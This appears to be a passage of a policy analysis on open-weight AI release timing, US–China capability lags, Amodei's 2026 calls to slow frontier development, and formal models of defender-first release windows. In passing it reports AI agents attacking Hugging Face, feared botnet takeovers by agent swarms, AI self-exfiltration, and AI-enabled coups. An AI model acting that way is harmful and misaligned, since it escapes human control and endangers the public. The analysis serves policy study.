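If the model is four months old when its weights come out, the results are as follows.

| Time between releases | Lag just after a release | Lag just before the next | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months | 10 months |

Epoch AI's average lag for the best open-weight models in early 2026 was four months, and none of these schedules would beat that. A laboratory that released weights every three months would have to release models only two and a half months old to match it. Few companies would do that with a product they were still selling at full price. The lag would be shorter if several laboratories took turns. If three of them each published a four-month-old model every six months, evenly spaced, a new one would appear every two months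 and the average lag would fall to five months.

American releases could meet the safety condition by following just behind Chinese models of equal ability. Anyone could already download the Chinese models, so the American ones would add little risk of misuse. The public would have better choices, and dangerous abilities would spread no faster. But the American schedule would depend on what Chinese companies had published. If Beijing stopped their releases, the American schedule would determine how fast dangerous abilities reached everyone, and the evaluators would have a much harder job.

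A developer would also have a strong reason to pressure the evaluator if it lost the safe harbour when its model failed the evaluation. If it kept the safe harbour, the public would get no weights while the largest laboratories went on cooperating. Congress could reduce the problem by accepting a weaker version of the model without the dangerous ability.

Like any fixed delay, a timetable also lets the capability gap widen if progress speeds up. Davidson and Hadshar's weight-sharing rule avoids this, but it would spread strong models more widely just when testing them was hardest.

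### Who has power when the weights are free

Three days after it unveiled K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model, but those companies need the same scarce chips. Amazon and Microsoft are among the firms best placed to host a model with trillions of parameters. Nvidia sells many of the chips and has acquired Hugging Face, where people go to find the models. Open weights take some power from the companies that train models, and much of it goes to the companies that own the hardware.

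Ordinary customers still gain a great deal. If ten companies host the same model, none can charge much more than the computing costs, and a customer cut off by one can switch to another. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that 98% of customers won't pay ten or twenty times more for a difference of one or two per cent. For them K3 is a real alternative to Claude, which limits what Anthropic can demand.

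But someone planning a coup belongs to the other 2%. In that case, the danger comes from the best system, which its owner may never have released. Zuckerberg recognises this when he says the most dangerous scenario is a leading laboratory training powerful models and keeping them for itself. An open release doesn't prevent this, because a company can publish an older model while keeping its newest one private.

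Zuckerberg also considers a self-improving AI that learns to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same computing power. If a laboratory with 2% of the world's computing power alone had such a system, it would have about twice the effective computing power of everyone else combined. A billion downloaded copies of an older model wouldn't close that gap, since there would be no extra chips to run them on. Rivals would need the method that made the new system efficient. Zuckerberg answers that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that companies like Meta must build enough computing power to keep most of it working for individuals. This relies on a handful of large companies checking one another, which falls far short of giving everyone power.

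Open weights therefore seem to protect well against high prices and sudden cut-offs, but only weakly against a decisive strategic advantage. The letter treats both kinds of risk as one problem.

### Where legislation stands

No American law bans open-weight models. After the outcry from Silicon Valley in July, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

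Congress has been more active, though mostly on Chinese models and chips. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House report of 20 November, which has 12 recommendations, urges the government to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A private company could still use them for customer service.

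Amodei's first measure has the best prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One candidate for inclusion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. That could slow the training of K3's successors, but it would not affect anyone who has already downloaded K3.

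Democrats will control both chambers from January. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

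## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development and the effect of fast followers

Chip controls and rules on open weights affect who can build or use AI of a given ability. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said the frontier itself should advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Rival developers would have to cooperate to slow it, and under the five-step argument, fast diffusion would make cooperation harder by increasing the number of rivals.

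### Why extra developers make a pause harder

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that an AI system can be dangerous to spread even if it is useless for making weapons. If it can help with AI research, more people can do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause more difficult. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose staff fear that advanced AI will cause human extinction. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

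Each new developer is another party that has to agree to the pause and have its computers monitored. If each developer independently has a 97% chance of keeping a promise to pause for a year, the chance that all of them keep it is about 91% with three developers and 40% with thirty. Developers would probably be more reliable if they could see their rivals complying, but someone would have to check thirty companies instead of three.

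In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) expect two problems to get worse if AI systems become able to improve AI very quickly. These are adaptation lag, in which safety tests and laws fall behind what AI can do, and proliferation, through theft or a system copying itself out of the company. The stakes would be higher than with an ordinary theft, because a stolen system could go on improving itself. Slower proliferation would give developers time to establish safety practices before more of them reach the frontier and coordination becomes harder.

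Clymer and colleagues concede that proliferation may also strengthen defences and make power less concentrated. They still recommend caution until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

Both papers describe a plausible mechanism, but neither measures it. No attempted pause has yet failed because too many developers had reached the frontier. The mechanism also requires more than widely available models, since someone who downloads a model still needs a great many chips to become a frontier developer. Barnett and Scher point out that large numbers of chips are easy to detect. Clymer and colleagues define rapid improvement with "little compute" as using less than a hundred times what a frontier developer uses for training, a limit far above what most thieves could get.

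A pause therefore probably needs the agreement of everyone with a huge data centre, who are far fewer than those with a good model. Better algorithms could increase the number whose agreement is needed. Barnett and Scher leave open how much proliferation would make an off switch unworkable.

### Amodei's proposal

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Amodei linked to it in September when he called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked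 computers.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers can't learn much about deceptive or power-seeking AI from models too weak to deceive anyone. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability and used that time to make AI safer.

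His plan has three steps.

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check what it does and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

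Amodei doesn't want China to overtake the United States during the slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to combine the slowdown with the curbs on chip exports and distillation he proposed in July, and with better protection against model theft. Anthropic has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

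### How companies and governments responded

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right." According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also supported the proposal. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg had already opposed any rule that would delay American releases by even a month.

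Action has lagged behind the calls to slow down. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Trump refused to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that he stressed America's lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI* reports that he also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". His administration has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help in an emergency but doesn't limit what either country builds. A White House accord also recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded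 evaluators.

Chinese state media were hostile. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from governing the technology. Amodei's insistence on tighter chip controls made the accusation easy to make.

On 30 November, Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants binding rules because a single company that ignored a voluntary agreement could endanger the public. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements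 in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, except for safety work.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period as an experiment. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay.

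### What happens to a leader that stops alone

If followers don't slow down, each month of delay reduces the leader's lead by a month. A leader that is four months ahead of its nearest follower would lose its lead after pausing for about four months, and after a year's pause it would be eight months behind. Slowing down has the same effect over a longer period. A leader that works at half speed for two years makes one year of progress, so it loses as much ground to the follower as it would by stopping for a year.

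A developer that wants an extra year has to start with a lead of more than a year or get its followers to slow down too, as in Bostrom's analysis of safety work.

No developer seems to be far ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is why he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a figure from Epoch AI that puts the average Chinese lag at about seven months. The article adds about two months, which is the writer's own guess, for models that American companies keep internal.

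Followers may not keep their pace, though, if they have been relying on the leader. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies distil American models, read American research and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price for it. It cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead, and distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind without any American work to follow.

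This gives a range for how long an American pause could last. Write *L* for the current lag and *X* for the extra lag the follower would have if it couldn't copy. The follower catches a stationary leader after

between *L* and *L* + *X* months.

The follower catches up in *L* months if it loses nothing when the leader stops. It takes at most *L* + *X* months, because by then it would have reached the same level by itself. For China, the range is about 7 to 13.5 months. The table applies these bounds to the year or two Amodei wants, and assumes that the nearest American rival is three months behind.

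| Who stops | Who carries on | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Its nearest American rival | Rival 9 months ahead | Rival 21 months ahead |
| All American companies | Chinese companies, which lose nothing | China 5 months ahead | China 17 months ahead |
| All American companies | Chinese companies, at the level they would have reached without copying | China 1–2 months behind | China 10–11 months ahead |

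A single company can't pause frontier development for a year without losing its lead. The whole American industry might just manage a year in the most favourable case, but a two-year pause would require China to take part. Even the most favourable case assumes that Chinese research doesn't speed up. If AI doubled the pace of that research, a seven-month gap would close in three and a half months.

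In the second row, Epoch AI's four-month figure for open-weight models would put China eight months ahead after a year. The value of copying is much less certain than the lag, because ChinaTalk says evidence on it is scarce, and IFP had to rely on cases such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments. ChinaTalk also mentions an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges that concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. This is good evidence that Chinese companies copy on a huge scale, but it doesn't show how many months they save.

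### When copying makes a slowdown easier

If a follower depends on the leader for half its progress, a leader that slows down also slows the follower, even without an agreement. This counts against the fourth step of the five-step argument, because relying on the leader helps followers catch up quickly but also ties them to its pace. An agreement to slow down needs to include only the followers who can keep advancing without the leader.

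If American companies kept developing models but held each one back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap between them to stay about the same or widen. But the delay wouldn't slow the growth of AI's abilities. It would also leave the best systems in private hands for longer, one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues fear could lead to a coup.

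Limits on computing power would slow the frontier itself. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so if each counts equally, a doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies used only a quarter of their computing power, they would have four times as much as their Chinese rivals, and their lead without copying would be about six and a half months. If copying still recovered half of that, the real lead would fall from six or seven months to about three. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under such restrictions, but probably not all of it.

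*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is even more optimistic. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power, and that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He expects the American company's advantage to make its research about 1.9 times as fast once both have equally capable AI. If so, the company could match its rival's research with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if American models were no better than Chinese ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

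Parrack also questions whether a slowdown would delay progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a company that worked more carefully might progress just as fast. He acknowledges that the argument depends on security, since China could eliminate much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing the weights or the best algorithms. The United States would still have more computing power, unless export controls had also failed.

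### How much delay is enough

ChinaTalk and Parrack think the United States can slow down alone, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it will probably need a deal with China. They mostly agree on the size of the lead, but Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. A lead of 7 or 14 months is useful if safety researchers need one more year, but far too short if they need ten.

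Nobody knows which of these is right. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to be able to build AI safely, or to notice in time if it can't.

Amodei's own measures would gain much less than a year. Lifland's group modelled a 60–90 day waiting period that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement to an AI model, which is a generous assumption. The median delay was about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay these by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. In the group's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

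These forecasts have wide margins of error and depend on the group's assumptions about how AI will speed up research. But a measure that holds up one input for six weeks will delay the final result by less than six weeks if the company keeps working on everything else. Most of the year that Amodei wants would have to come from regulators blocking models that are too dangerous, and he hasn't suggested any thresholds for this.

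Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude are needed to reach the critical level of ability once self-improvement takes off, so 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

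Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In Barnett and Scher's version, a large American lead allows the United States to pause at home first, which gives time for talks and proves that it takes the danger seriously, because it has given something up. A pause only during talks could fit inside a seven-month lead, but it would use up some of that lead even if the talks failed.

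### Agreements among a few leaders

When capabilities spread slowly, fewer companies have to agree to a slowdown, but those companies would also gain the most from keeping others out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A leading company that persuades everyone to slow down together keeps its lead with less effort.

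Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about the proposed law. Freedom Bunker reports that he expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asks who would restrain the officials with the power to shut AI companies down, a problem the coup scenarios also raise.

Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, so it wouldn't burden start-ups with paperwork. A growing company would face difficulty later, as it approached the frontier and had to satisfy a regulator that had learned its job from Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether the regulator would favour those two is conjecture, since neither it nor the law exists yet. But they have an incentive to seek favourable treatment, and Anthropic has already restricted one of its models in a way that hindered rival developers, citing safety.

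A cartel would be harder to hide if the evaluators had to report to the public as well as to the companies and the government. Leaving other countries free to develop AI up to the same limits would also make it harder to hide.

### Whether close rivals bargain more readily

A government that expects to win a race has little reason to call it off. Trump's answer to Amodei fits this, because he cited America's lead as something to protect. If China had caught up, he might see the race as a gamble and be more willing to bargain. The fast spread of capabilities could then make an agreement between the two countries more likely, even though it would also bring in more parties. However, one president's remark is weak evidence, and close rivals can also race harder because each thinks it might win.

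A very large lead could also be dangerous because it might provoke China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage in that situation. A Chinese government that felt secure in its own position would presumably be less tempted to resort to sabotage, but nobody can test that in advance.

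The effect of an agreement depends on its terms as well as on the size of the lead. If the United States and China both freeze their AI at its current level, China stays about seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they instead agree on a ceiling at today's American level, China can catch up before it has to stop, and the United States gives up its lead. The leader will prefer a freeze and the follower a ceiling. A smaller lag leaves less to argue about, because the two options then have more similar results.

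Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States tightens chip controls to keep it behind. China might still agree to share accident reports, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so, but it has much less reason to slow its own companies down for a rival that intends to stay ahead.

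## Formal models of how long to delay a release

A developer that has finished a dangerous model has to decide how long to hold it back, whether or not its rivals have agreed to slow down. If waiting lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risk of concentrated power, the developer could add the two risks and choose the delay with the smallest total. This gives a delay somewhere between zero and forever only if the total risk falls and later rises as the delay gets longer.

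### Two invented curves

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that everyone else gets a new capability *t* months after its first developer. The chance that the developer uses its lead to take power rises with the delay towards 10%:

*C*(*t*) = 0.10 × (1 − e^(−*t*/24))

The chance of catastrophic misuse starts at 6% and falls as defenders use the time to prepare:

*M*(*t*) = 0.06 × e^(−*t*/6)

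The 24 and the 6 control how quickly each risk changes. Concentration risk rises about 63% of the way to its maximum in 24 months, while misuse risk falls by about 63% in six months.

Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it removes more misuse risk than it adds concentration risk. The two effects balance when

(0.10/24) × e^(−*t*/24) = (0.06/6) × e^(−*t*/6)

which simplifies to e^(*t*/8) = 2.4, so

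*t* = 8 × ln 2.4 ≈ 7 months.

The total risk is then about 4.4%, compared with 6% for no delay and 10% for an endless one, so a moderate delay is best with these curves.

Swapping the 24 and the 6 describes a world in which a leader can seize power after a few months' head start, while hospitals and power stations need years to prepare. The same calculation gives a turning point at about 15 months, but the total risk there is at its maximum, 12.4%. Someone who solved the equation without checking whether the answer was a minimum would pick the worst delay. The best policy is immediate diffusion, which carries a 6% risk, compared with 10% for an endless delay.

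Smaller changes also matter, as the table shows.

| Change to the original example | Best delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 4.4% |
| Misuse risk starts at 12% | 12.5 months | 5.6% |
| Misuse risk starts at 2% | None | 2.0% |
| Concentration risk rises twice as fast | 2.2 months | 5.8% |
| Concentration risk rises three times as fast | None | 6.0% |
| The 24 and the 6 change places | None | 6.0% |

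Concentration risk would rise faster if AI progress sped up, because a leader would need less time to build the same capability gap. If the pace of progress doubled and defenders worked no faster, the best delay would fall from seven months to about two. That delay would be only about 0.2 percentage points better than immediate release.

An intermediate delay is best when misuse risk falls faster than concentration risk rises at first, but more slowly later. Whether the real risks follow this pattern is an empirical question. The calculation also assumes that everyone except the developer gets the capability on the same day.

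### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction delays some people much more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for a laboratory that already has a dangerous model.

- Under controlled access, people can use the model only through the laboratory's servers or another gated route.
- Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory releases the weights, with safeguards, up to two years later.
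- Under safeguarded open weights, the laboratory releases the weights immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Under minimally restricted open weights, it releases them immediately without those safeguards.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can often get around a restriction by stealing the weights, distilling the model or using a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, so they become dangerous when a model is easy to get. Defenders include large companies but also many small organisations and volunteers, who may have fewer ways around a restriction than a state agency.

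Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year, the probability that it has one after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

In the baseline case, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders take about 1.43. After one year of restriction, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance.

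Immediate release would raise both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. Commey shows more generally that when a capability is equally useful to both groups, whichever group is slower to find substitutes gains more from release and loses more from restriction.

This weakens the case for restricting a model to keep it from foreign spies, but it doesn't show that release is better, because the capability may be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of the paper's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them, so they still gain more than defenders from release after a year. Opportunistic adversaries may gain the most, because they had almost no chance of finding a substitute.

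### Adding up the harm

To compare the policies, Commey needs a measure of how far attackers are ahead of defenders. With the paper's baseline numbers, the attackers' advantage is

0.05 + 1.10 × *X*_S − (0.95 + 0.55 × *n*) × *X*_D

*X*_S is 1 once sophisticated adversaries can use the capability and 0 before that, and *X*_D is defined the same way for defenders. *n* measures how widely defenders are using the capability, and is 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 1 after an open release. The 0.55 represents the extra protection from many people looking after different software in different places.

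When both groups have the capability, the attackers' advantage is about 0.10 under controlled access. A safeguarded open release raises the defenders' term to 1.5, but the safeguards also hinder defenders, which reduces that term by 13%. The attackers' advantage is then about −0.16, so the defenders are ahead. The argument for open weights as a defence relies on the protection added by wider participation. Without that protection, the 0.55 would be zero and the safeguards would leave defenders slightly worse off than under controlled access.

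The welfare produced by a policy is

*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) × (*b* − *h* − *m*) d*t* − *I*

where *b* is the yearly benefit from things such as privacy, competition and local control, *h* is the harm from the attackers' advantage, and *m* is the harm from opportunistic misuse. *I* is a one-time loss, which mainly represents the fact that nobody can recall released weights. The discount rate *ρ* is 0.35, so the model gives much less weight to later years. Harm grows faster than the attackers' advantage, so a large advantage does disproportionate damage.

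The table gives the baseline results in arbitrary units, along with the conditions that favour each policy. A number closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | Fairly high opportunistic misuse |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | Moderate misuse, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | Severe misuse, and adversaries who find substitutes slowly |
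| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | Very little misuse |

Even though experts can remove them, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse in the baseline case, since many casual users won't bother to retrain a model. But if misuse is rare to begin with, the safeguards mostly inconvenience honest people.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Safeguarded open weights came first in 26.8% of cases when the value of distributed defence was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 60.4% when it was in the highest quarter.

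These percentages depend on which combinations the researcher chose to include, so they are not the chance that each policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access and safeguarded open weights nearly tied, winning 32.3% and 33.4% of the cases.

The best defender-first window in the baseline case lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows. The figure also depends on inputs that are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

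### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* per year and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of this is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*_S) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*_S)*τ*))

The baseline *μ* is 2.5, so a typical defender needs about five months. A six-month window then succeeds about 60% of the time and a 1.72-year window about 72%. An endless window would also succeed only about 72% of the time, because in the remaining cases the adversaries find a substitute first.

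After the first few months, lengthening the window helps much less than making defenders faster. If *μ* doubled to 5, a six-month window would succeed about 80% of the time. This supports funding people who can test and install patches, the step that held up many open-source projects during Project Glasswing.

The baseline may also overestimate how long adversaries need. The open-weight GLM-5.3 took about five months to nearly match Mythos Preview at building attacks. If adversaries needed five months on average, *λ*_S would be 2.4 instead of 0.95, and even an endless window would succeed only about half the time.

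GLM-5.3 also reveals a weakness in Commey's model, which assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. An open release by another company gives both groups a substitute on the same day. Commey acknowledges leaving out such common shocks, but they may be the main way restrictions on cyber capabilities end. They would also narrow the difference between the two groups' delays, though a group without enough chips or staff might still be unable to use the newly released model.

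Commey would tie the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, so that a laboratory can't claim to have given defenders a head start merely because some months have passed. This seems sensible as long as there is also a final date. Otherwise, slow progress at a few power stations could justify keeping the model private long after attackers had something similar.

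### A laboratory that weighs the cost of waiting

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race to patch software. A laboratory announces how long defenders will have a new model to themselves, and then a defender and an attacker compete over a few software flaws. The laboratory chooses the length of this head start by predicting how both will behave. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and the others respond.

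The game lasts 48 one-week rounds. The laboratory chooses a window of *W* weeks. If *W* is zero, both sides get the new model immediately. Otherwise, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker uses the previous generation until the window ends. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model throughout.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw. The probability that an attempt at one of these steps succeeds depends on the AI model.

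For a single flaw, these probabilities give a rough idea of who finishes first. If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The table adds up these average times, using the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It leaves out the attacker's option of studying a patch.

| Models | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
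|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up both, but the attacker gains more because two steps of the defender's work, shipping the patch and waiting for users to install it, don't get faster. Giving it only to the defender lets the defender win. An embargo doesn't help, since the attacker also wins when both sides have the old model. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, not from a general improvement in everyone's models.

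This problem appears fairly new from the same arithmetic. With the paper's estimates for GPT-4o and OpenAI's o4-mini, the defender would ship a patch slightly before the attacker had an exploit, even if both sides used the same model. The attacker first gains an advantage with Claude Opus 4.5, and that advantage grows with Mythos Preview, whose largest improvement was in writing exploits.

The laboratory's payoff is

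*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *c* × *W*

where *u* is the defender's welfare and *c* is what each week of waiting costs the laboratory. One unit of harm is a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. With two flaws and *c* set at 0.05, the best window is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. The defender's welfare is 3.48 units higher than with immediate public release, the waiting costs 1.2 units, and so the net gain is 2.28. The attacker strikes about a fifth less often.

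To allow for uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of success probabilities for each of four transitions between models. A defender-first window was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. They claim that their analysis identifies a good strategy but not exactly how long it should last.

### Reasons to distrust the 168 days

The caution about the duration is justified. The best window is 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two. With more than a handful of flaws, the game becomes too large to solve, and Anthropic's scan of open-source software had flagged 6,202 as severe by late May. Real companies can work on many flaws at once, so the window wouldn't keep growing by 12 weeks for each one, but nobody can tell from a game with two flaws how long the window should be for thousands.

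The cost of waiting is also a guess. Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders access first was best for the Mythos release at every cost they tried, but the best length for that head start depended on the cost.

GPT-5.1 estimated the success probabilities from benchmark results while playing five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Because one model played all five, their estimates probably share many of its mistakes. The random draws capture how much the five disagreed, so they may greatly understate how far off all five estimates could be.

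Most importantly, the game assumes that the attacker can get the new model only from the laboratory, whereas in reality other developers catch up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out about 22 weeks after the Mythos announcement, so the game's 24-week window would have lasted about two weeks longer than the actual head start. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, because the game doesn't include rival developers. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, while Commey's model centres on the possibility of substitutes.

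Some evidence from outside the models suggests that a defender-first window can work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared technology firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and still fixed reported flaws as quickly, and attackers did not exploit more flaws than before. Independent bug hunters reported about half as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and more in other firms' code, so some of the benefit probably spread to companies without access.

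### Where power concentration enters the models

Landolt and colleagues don't count power concentration as a harm. The laboratory in their game never threatens anyone, and a longer window only costs it money. Adding the harm from the laboratory's power to *c* would raise *c* and shorten the window. But *c* is the same every week, whereas the extra power from another week's lead might be trivial in an ordinary year and enormous while AI was rapidly improving itself.

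Commey comes closer, with a model that allows for a one-time loss under controlled access. The paper lists political capture as one possible cause of this loss, and adds that surveillance and dependence on the provider could reduce the yearly benefit of controlled access. But the baseline leaves out the permanent risks of controlled access by setting the one-time loss to zero, while it gives a safeguarded open release a loss of 0.38 because nobody can undo it.

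In the baseline case, the defender-first window beats immediate safeguarded release by only 0.045. If a positive loss for restriction is added to the paper's formulas and nothing else changes, immediate release becomes the best policy once that loss exceeds about 0.11, which is less than a third of the loss assigned to the open release. In Commey's wider tests, the loss for restriction goes as high as 0.65, and controlled access is the best policy about half as often in the highest quarter of that range as in the lowest.

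Including a fairly small amount of concentration risk could reverse the baseline recommendation. This doesn't show that immediate release is right, because a loss of 0.11 has no obvious meaning in terms of coups or tyranny.

Even then, the model would describe the danger in an odd way. The adversaries are outsiders who want the laboratory's model, whereas someone planning an AI-enabled coup might run the laboratory. Commey discusses a state that already has an adequate substitute, and the same reasoning applies to an insider. Restricting the model doesn't delay the insider at all, but it does take a tool away from people who might stop them. With the baseline numbers, safeguarded release is then better if its yearly benefits, after subtracting the extra misuse, are greater than

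0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.13.

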